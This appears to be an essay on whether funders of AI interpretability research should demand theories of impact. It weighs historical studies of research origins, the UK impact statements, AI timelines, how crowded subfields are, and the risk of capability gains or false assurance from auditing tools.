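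Patents are an imperfect measure too. Inventors cite articles partly to meet legal requirements, and a patent may cite an article that depended on earlier research the study would miss. Counting patents also gives a minor improvement the same weight as a breakthrough. The comparison for approved drugs comes closer to measuring important results, and in that comparison basic research took longer to produce results but ended up with a similar record.

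### Tracing inventions back to their origins

In the 1960s, two American agencies studied where useful inventions come from. *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) examined 20 weapons and other pieces of military equipment, including the Polaris missile and a navigation satellite. Teams of specialists looked for advances that the previous generation of equipment had lacked and traced each to its origin. They identified 710 "events", each made up of a new idea and the work that first tested it.

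Researchers had a specific military system in mind in 61 per cent of the events. More than 85 per cent of the technological events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem. These results seem to favour asking researchers to name a use in advance.

The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) responded to Hindsight's early findings and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. It traced five civilian innovations: the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the magnetic materials used in computer memory, and matrix isolation, a chemical technique. All five originated in research done without a practical purpose, and such research made up about 70 per cent of all the events it recorded.

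Much of the difference comes from how far back each study looked. Hindsight counted only work done after the Second World War, and each team had about three months per system. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s and traced computer memory to research on crystals in 1895. It found that most of the research without a practical aim took place at least 15 years before the innovation. A study with a short window will miss much of this work because most inventions depend on some old science.

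The agencies also classified research differently, and each had a stake in the answer. The Defense Department wanted to spend efficiently, while the National Science Foundation funds research without a practical aim and would have struggled to defend its budget if Hindsight was right.

Neither study can show whether requiring a specific use selects better research, because both started from inventions that succeeded. Even if we take Hindsight's 61 per cent as the share of useful research that would have met this requirement, we don't know how much useless research would also have met it. If 80 per cent of the failed military projects were also aimed at a specific system, the requirement would have made the selection worse.

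*Project HINDSIGHT* found that the scientific work most of the systems relied on, such as the research behind transistors and rocket propellants, was mostly independent of any particular weapon. But the people guiding it were "acutely aware" of the problems engineers faced. The report concluded that having a specific application was not enough to predict whether anyone would use the research, and that it might matter more whether scientists knew what engineers needed and engineers knew which scientists were working on it.

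A funder could apply this to interpretability by asking the Eiffel Tower researcher what auditors find difficult, instead of asking her to predict how they will use her results. She could find out by talking to some auditors, and a curious researcher could answer as well as one with a detailed plan.

Hindsight also found that some important scientific contributions came from people their field did not regard as experts. In a sample of these cases, colleagues had disagreed sharply about whether the approach had any merit, and each successful researcher had left the group and found new funding. A single panel in control of all the money could have stopped this work if it had found the case for it unconvincing. The report recommended that every field have several sources of funding.

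### Britain's impact statements

From 2009, the British research councils required nearly all applicants to submit a two-page plan called "Pathways to Impact" and a summary of up to 4,000 characters. The summary described who outside universities would benefit from the research and how, and the plan explained how the applicant would reach them, according to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*.

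UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), which brings the councils together, dropped both documents from March 2020. Its public reasons were mostly administrative. *Pathways to Impact* (UKRI, 2020) explains that the change would reduce bureaucracy, and that a separate section was no longer necessary because impact had become a core consideration throughout the application. In an internal memo, UKRI credited the requirement with changing researchers' culture but admitted that the information "does not, in the majority of cases, enable us to make better funding decisions" (quoted in the introduction to *Coherence Front to Back Key to Usable Impact Statements*, Benneworth and Olmos Peñuela, 2020).

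The UK government (2020) gave a reason closer to Ngo's, describing the old rule as an "unnecessary requirement to precisely forecast" the long-term benefits of projects with unpredictable results. *The Government wants to make applications easier*, a column in Research Professional News, disputed this description and said that misrepresenting an old policy is never a good sign. The councils had asked for plans to reach people who might benefit, which are much easier to write than precise forecasts.

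The memo is the most direct evidence on whether asking improves selection, because it comes from a funder with more than ten years' experience of asking. But it is a judgement about a particular form. The University of Oxford's *What do the recent changes to Pathways to Impact mean* describes a perception that applicants often left the statement until the end and that it hardly affected funding decisions. If reviewers ignored the answers, the answers could not have improved selection, however informative they were. Having a reviewer question each of the Eiffel Tower researcher's six steps is a very different way of using the answers.

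UKRI also continued to ask about impact after it dropped the compulsory statement that took the same form for every discipline. Its engineering and physical sciences council no longer scores impact separately, but reviewers still consider an applicant's approach to achieving it as part of the proposal's quality. They also judge the project's national importance. In early 2022, UKRI asked researchers for feedback on how the new arrangement was working.

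### Invented justifications

When funding depends on the answer, asking about expected impact also changes what applicants write. Suppose the filter lets through 80 per cent of the breakthroughs and 40 per cent of the dead ends, and applicants then learn which impact stories reviewers like. If 75 per cent of the dead ends now get through, the funder's average falls from 0.78 breakthroughs to 0.43, which is barely better than picking at random. The process also takes up many days of the applicants' time.

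The outcome is worse if the people with the best ideas are more reluctant to exaggerate. Suppose only 40 per cent of the breakthroughs pass, because the researchers proposing them admit they don't know what the work will be good for, while 60 per cent of the dead ends pass. The average is then 0.27, which is lower than if the funder had not asked.

Some evidence suggests that this pressure affects honesty. *Epistemic corruption and the research impact agenda* (Chubb, 2021) draws on interviews with British and Australian academics about the period from 2012 to 2014, when both countries were pressing researchers to show the wider benefits of their work. It concludes that the system encouraged "epistemic vices", habits of mind that get in the way of knowledge, such as carelessness about the truth. Interviews can show that this happens but not how often, and these interviews cover the system's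 early years, before people had become used to it.

Interpretability researchers could easily invent justifications for their projects, because reviewers can't check claims about AI systems that don't exist yet. They can check more specific claims, such as whether auditors lack a tool for a certain task or whether the simplest existing method already does it. A funder who asks about these would get fewer invented answers than one who asks how the project will make advanced AI safe.

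Asking for expected impact may also change what researchers propose, for better or worse. Ngo fears that people who expect the question will stop thinking of their most original ideas. If this removed one of the two breakthroughs from the 100 proposals, the filter would leave the average at 0.40, where it started, instead of raising it to 0.78. But someone who writes out how her project would have an impact might notice an implausible step and design a better project. UKRI's memo suggests that the British statements did more to change how researchers thought about impact than to help reviewers choose, although this change doesn't prove that the research improved.

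### From medicine to a small, young field

The evidence from within interpretability is more limited. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) used citations and a survey of researchers to study how interpretability and related analysis had influenced research on language technology. They found that people outside interpretability often cite this work and that many new methods build on its findings, but that the most influential papers outside the field tended to cite interpretability work without being driven by it. The study doesn't compare projects that had a stated use with projects that didn't. Much of the influence it found also went into better language systems, which a safety funder may not want to pay for.

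Four of the five recent projects that Google DeepMind's team describes would have passed a filter requiring researchers to name a problem. This doesn't show that the filter selects better research, because nobody knows how many failed projects would also have passed. Probably most would have, because naming a problem is easy.

Some of the findings from medicine should carry over to interpretability. Interpretability researchers, like biologists, publish results that strangers may use, so they will probably also have trouble predicting who will use them. There is no obvious reason to expect a project's subject to predict its value better in interpretability than it did at NIH. People in any field are likely to exaggerate when they are under pressure to justify their work.

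The case for funding people is harder to apply to interpretability. HHMI can choose scientists with long records, while many interpretability applicants are students or have only recently joined the field. A funder could give an experienced researcher several years of freedom, but would have little basis for choosing among newcomers. The benefits of that freedom may also arrive too late if advanced AI comes soon. Even directed basic research took about nine years to be used in the weapons that Project Hindsight studied, and some of the undirected research took 20 or more.

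NIH can also tolerate being wrong about individual projects because it funds hundreds of thousands of grants, and a few very successful ones can make up for the rest. A funder who supports 20 interpretability projects might easily miss every breakthrough, whichever method she uses to choose them. If only a few funders support the field and they all agree on what makes a theory of impact convincing, a researcher they reject has nowhere else to apply, unlike the outsiders in Hindsight.

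But an interpretability researcher can often test an idea on a public model within weeks, whereas an NIH grant typically runs for three to five years. A funder of interpretability can therefore pay for a short trial and look at the results before deciding whether to fund the rest, so she relies much less on the applicant's foresight.

Funders could also test the requirement itself by scoring every theory of impact, reserving a few grants for proposals with low scores, and later comparing the results. Breakthroughs are too rare for this to work quickly. If two in every 100 proposals would lead to a breakthrough, it would take about 500 proposals to include ten, and funders would have to fund enough of the 500 to find out which ten they were. They would need an earlier sign of success, such as whether anyone outside the project had used the finding within two years.

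An easy version of this test is already possible, because reviewers for the 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability flagged some of the papers as not actionable enough. If other people use those papers as often as the rest, the reviewers were poor judges of what would be useful.

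## How deadlines, crowding and possible harm change the answer

Funders of medical research can wait 20 years for a discovery to prove useful. Those who fund interpretability to make advanced AI safer may not have that long, because a finding can't prevent a disaster that has already happened. They also have to consider how many people are already doing similar work and whether a project's results could do harm. Depending on the answers, they may ask some researchers for a theory of impact and not others.

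### How much time is left

Google DeepMind's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that quick feedback would matter even if artificial general intelligence (AGI) were 20 years away, because long-term progress usually comes in shorter steps and researchers who can test each step get further for the same effort. The team also thinks AGI could well arrive in two to five years, and it gives extra weight to work that would be useful by then. It considers futures where AGI arrives that soon the most important to influence. They are also some of the easiest to prepare for, since today's models would be a better guide to the dangerous ones.

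An exploratory project that became useful after eight years would satisfy the ten-year premise, but the extra weight on the near future counts against it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose a researcher has two years for a project. A directed project has a 30 per cent chance of producing one unit of value as soon as she finishes. An exploratory project has a 2 per cent chance of producing 20 units, but other people would need six more years to turn her finding into something useful. With no deadline, the directed project is worth 0.3 units on average and the exploratory project 0.4, so she should explore.

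Now suppose that neither project is worth anything if advanced AI arrives before its results are ready. If P₂ is the chance that at least two years remain and P₈ is the chance that at least eight do, the values become

directed project = 0.3 × P₂

exploratory project = 0.4 × P₈

Exploring is better only if P₈ is more than three quarters of P₂. If she puts P₂ at 90 per cent and P₈ at 50 per cent, the directed project is better, at 0.27 compared with 0.20 for exploring.

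To connect this to a forecast, suppose advanced AI has the same chance of arriving each year until it does. If there is a 50% chance that it arrives within m years, then P₈ / P₂ = 2^(−6/m). The last two columns show each project's value if the first two years pass safely.

| Even chance of arrival within | P₈ / P₂ | Directed project | Exploratory project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
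| 6 years | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 12 years | 0.71 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 24 years | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The two projects are equally good if advanced AI arrives in a little over 14 years, around 2041. Forecasts differ by decades and fall on both sides of that date. A researcher whose best guess is 2032 should choose the directed project, and one whose best guess is 2050 should explore. The shape of the forecast also matters, because someone who is sure that advanced AI won't arrive for ten years should explore even if she expects it soon afterwards.

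The 2 per cent chance of a breakthrough may matter more than the forecast, and nobody can estimate it precisely enough to settle the choice. At 1.5 per cent, the two projects would be equally valuable with no deadline. At 8 per cent, she should explore even with a 50 per cent chance of advanced AI within three years. The example also assumes that both projects take the same amount of her time. If the exploratory project took all her time for eight years, she could complete four directed ones in that period, worth 1.2 units in total, and exploring would be worth less even without a deadline.

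A funder who expects advanced AI soon therefore has good reason to ask when a result could be useful. An applicant can often answer that without describing every step. The researcher in the Eiffel Tower example may not know who would use her lie detector, but she probably knows whether it is two years or ten years away.

Short timelines also make findings about today's models more likely to still apply. Google DeepMind's team expects that if dangerous systems arrive soon, they will look fairly similar to current language models. Someone who expects a very different kind of AI has more reason to favour basic science. But the team doubts that people can easily tell which findings will carry over, and suggests studying subjects that have stayed relevant across many network designs, such as superposition.

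One reader of the team's post argued that if timelines are too short for the real work, people should try to get more time, and researchers should consider moving into activism and policy. In the example, a slowdown that raised P₈ from 50 to 70 per cent while P₂ stayed at 90 would make the exploratory project slightly better (0.28 to 0.27). Someone who wants more basic science might therefore do more for it by working on policy, if they have a realistic chance of affecting the outcome.

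### When AI systems do the research

AI systems already do some interpretability research. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists among the field's successes that researchers have made some investigations systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. If agents make research faster, exploratory work gains more than directed work because it takes longer to pay off. If they halved both times in the example, the directed project would pay off in one year and the exploratory one in four. The gap would shrink from six years to three, and the projects would be equal if there were an even chance of advanced AI within about seven years instead of 14.

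But the same agents can also speed up AI development. If they halve the time until advanced AI arrives too, the comparison doesn't change. Exploration benefits only if automation helps safety research more than it helps the companies building AI.

Agents are also unlikely to speed up every part of the work equally. In late 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training programme, held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Some teams at leading AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years. Experienced engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior ones, who often accepted badly designed code that someone later had to rewrite. The organisations expected research taste (the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities) to become more valuable as AI took over routine work.

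Exploration depends more than most research on being able to tell real discoveries from false ones. Suppose, using invented figures, that agents investigate 1,000 ideas, of which 20 are real discoveries and 5 per cent of the other 980 look like discoveries by accident. Even if the agents recognise all 20, the researcher receives 69 promising results, of which 49 are false. She has saved months of experiments but has to work out which results to believe. Fast exploration therefore makes it less important to demand a theory of impact before anyone starts, but more important to test the results strictly afterwards.

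### How crowded the field is

In 2023, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie thought too many newcomers were choosing interpretability. He cited the training programme ARENA, where 14 of 16 final projects were on interpretability, and Apart Research's hackathons, where interpretability events drew 3.12 times as many participants as the others. Interpretability places at MATS were among the hardest to get, and Segerie worried that rejected applicants were losing motivation. He was less confident that too many senior researchers worked on the subject. This evidence is now three years old, and it reflects newcomers' interests more than the field's actual work.

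*Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* gives more recent estimates, counted in full-time researchers. These are the largest agendas and some of the more practical ones:

| Agenda | Aim | Estimated full-time researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Work out a model's internal algorithm | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into interpretable features, as SAEs do | 50–100 |
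| Monitoring concepts | Find and watch directions for concepts such as deception | 50–100 |
| Activation engineering | Steer models by changing their activations | 20–100 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Solve specific safety problems with simple tools | 30–60 |
| Lie and deception detectors | Catch models saying what they believe to be false | 10–50 |

These ranges are wide, and the agendas overlap. The review's estimates for its 14 interpretability agendas add up to between 384 and 934 people, while *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that only about 600 people work in all of technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022. The review may define the field more broadly, but it also seems to count some people more than once, since it names the same ten people under both pragmatic interpretability and "other interpretability".

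Pragmatic interpretability looks neglected beside reverse engineering, but the gap depends largely on what counts as pragmatic. If we add concept monitoring, activation engineering and lie detectors, the total rises to between 110 and 310 people, compared with 150 to 300 for reverse engineering and sparse coding together. The broader pragmatic count is probably too high, because not everyone who builds a lie detector tests it on a realistic task. Google DeepMind's team thinks the field has too much curiosity-driven basic science, but that category is broader than reverse engineering, and the team admits that it can't easily tell whether ambitious reverse engineering is overcrowded.

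The estimates also date from the same month as the team's post, so they can't show how many people have since followed its advice.

### What the next researcher should do

The team's advice is for the marginal researcher, the next person deciding what to work on. Someone can accept it and still think ambitious work is the better approach overall, because the first people to work on a problem usually take the most promising projects, and each later person adds less.

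Suppose the total value of an approach grows with the square root of the number of people working on it, and that ambitious work is inherently better (these are again invented figures):

value of ambitious work = 10 × √n

value of pragmatic work = 8 × √n

If 150 people do ambitious work and 45 do pragmatic work (the midpoints of the review's estimates for reverse engineering and pragmatic interpretability), the totals are about 122 and 54. One more person would add about 0.4 to the ambitious total or 0.6 to the pragmatic one, so she should choose pragmatic work. After about 30 people had moved from ambitious to pragmatic work, the next person would add the same amount to either total. If 60 moved because they had all read the same advice, some should move back.

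The argument fails if an approach needs a minimum number of people before it works. Researchers trying to understand a whole network might build on one another's methods, so the 151st researcher could add more than the 100th. Leo Gao's supporters could argue that spreading people across many approaches would leave too few for the most difficult one. The team's advice therefore depends partly on its doubts about ambitious work, not just on the headcounts.

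Crowding also varies between topics within an approach. The team thinks it is much easier to have a large impact by studying reasoning models than by studying SAEs, because fewer people have studied reasoning models. It warns that when a finding goes viral, as emergent misalignment did, many other researchers will have the same idea for a follow-up. Even if every step in a project's theory of impact is sound, another team may finish first, so a funder would also have to ask what would happen if the applicant didn't do the project.

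### Newcomers and teams with early access

Junior researchers have less room for long explorations than senior ones. In the MATS interviews, AI safety organisations said they had too few senior people to supervise newcomers, so they preferred to hire researchers who needed little guidance. Employers relied heavily on references from people who had worked directly with a candidate. Fellowships provide such references, but organisations complained that a three-month project is often too short to show whether someone can work independently.

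A fellow who spent two months exploring without a result would have used up most of her time. If she limited each exploration to two weeks, she could try about six directions. With a written theory of impact, her supervisor could question a weak step in half an hour instead of discovering the problem after weeks of work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* advises people whose explorations repeatedly produce no results to switch to focused projects for a while, since the skills they learn will make later explorations more productive.

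Newcomers who are given only well-defined projects, and so always work from a supervisor's theory of impact, may never learn to choose a direction themselves. According to MATS Research, employers currently want people who can run experiments quickly on an existing agenda. But most of the technical organisations it interviewed expected people who create new agendas to become more valuable within two years, because AI will do more of the routine work. A programme could give each fellow a focused project and a few weeks to explore, and judge the exploration on how well the fellow decided what to pursue and what to drop.

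Teams with early access to new models, such as Lindsey's at Anthropic, can work under looser rules. A researcher loses little by continuing without a plan if one look in three turns up something important, but she needs a way to decide when to stop if only one in 50 does (both rates are invented). Early access can also bring a deadline. A team auditing a model before release has to answer certain questions by a set date, even if it finds other interesting things along the way.

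### Counting possible harm

Segerie wanted a theory of impact to count harms as well as benefits, and to explain how researchers would deal with any risks they created. He worried about more capable AI partly because developers can measure speed and accuracy much more easily than safety, so they may find it easier to use a new insight to build a better model than to supervise one.

One example is the work on induction heads, which Potts and Segerie both credit with leading to better designs for language models. Segerie also points to the logit lens, a method for reading a model's provisional prediction of the next word from its middle layers. Researchers have used a very similar method to make models run faster by skipping the remaining layers once the prediction has settled. But their paper doesn't cite the logit lens, and they may have had the idea independently. The case for induction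 heads is stronger, but neither example shows how much later the progress would have come without the interpretability work. AI companies employ many people to improve their models, and someone else might have found the same design a few months later.

Some safety researchers deliberately look for improvements of this kind. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* describes an agenda at the company AE Studio that prioritizes methods that make a model both safer and more capable. Developers have an obvious reason to adopt such methods. Whether the capability gain is a drawback depends on how much safer the model becomes and whether the method leaves less time to solve the remaining problems.

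False assurance can do harm even if it makes no model more capable. Suppose a developer has 100 models, of which 20 are dangerous (invented figures). It can't tell which, so it cautiously releases only 50, of which ten are dangerous on average. Then it buys an auditing tool that catches eight of the 20 dangerous models and raises no false alarms. The developer trusts the tool and releases the other 92 models, 12 of which are dangerous. More dangerous models are now in use, even though the tool worked exactly as its makers described. It would have had to catch more than ten of the 20 to reduce the number of dangerous models released.

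The Eiffel Tower researcher's six steps don't cover this possibility. The last two describe what happens when auditors catch a lying model, but not what a developer does when her tool finds nothing. In a seventh step, she could tell auditors how many lies the tool missed in tests and warn them not to treat a clean result as proof of safety. She can't control whether they listen, but a funder can at least ask how the developer makes its decisions now.

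### Curiosity and the growth of AI

A commenter on the Google DeepMind team's post agreed with Ngo that curiosity often leads to important science, but asked whether it hadn't also been the main driver of AI progress until commercial incentives took over in recent years. The commenter hesitated to encourage even safety researchers to follow their curiosity, because work that isn't strategic enough can do harm. As an example, the commenter cited their own early interest in cryptocurrency, which grew out of curiosity and might have done more harm than good.

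Ngo answered that in the first few decades of AI, researchers were trying to understand cognition. In his view, deep learning, especially at enormous scale, rose when the field put that aim on hold to improve results that were easier to measure. He conceded that a theory like this is easy to fit after the fact, and suggested a way to test it. If he is right, researchers should have avoided deep learning partly because they thought it explained little about thinking. He suspected that they did but had not looked it up.

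Even if his history is right, it doesn't show that research aimed at understanding is safe. The researchers who found induction heads were trying to understand language models, and other people used the finding to improve them. Ngo's argument that nobody can foresee the uses of a discovery also applies to harmful uses. If a researcher can't predict who will use her work, she can't assume that most users will care about safety.

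The commenter thought good strategy in a fast-changing world requires a lot of explicit reasoning about consequences, and doubted that curiosity or virtue could replace it. The commenter was asked for examples of such reasoning going well and named the game theory of nuclear deterrence and the influence of economics on government policy, but admitted that people are generally very bad at it. Ngo replied that if people are so bad at something, they should look for strategies that don't depend on it. He found economics the most convincing example and wasn't sure whether game theory had made nuclear war more or less likely.

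A theory of impact is exactly this kind of reasoning, and Ngo's reply is a fair warning about long theories. The warning applies less to a short prediction that the researcher can soon check. A researcher who has just found a mechanism knows much more about its likely uses than she did before she started, so she can better judge the possible harm. Before deciding what to publish, she could ask a colleague who builds language models whether the finding would help with a new design. If she keeps the result private, other safety researchers can't check it or build on it. But she would be weighing an actual finding, which she could have made without writing a theory of impact first.
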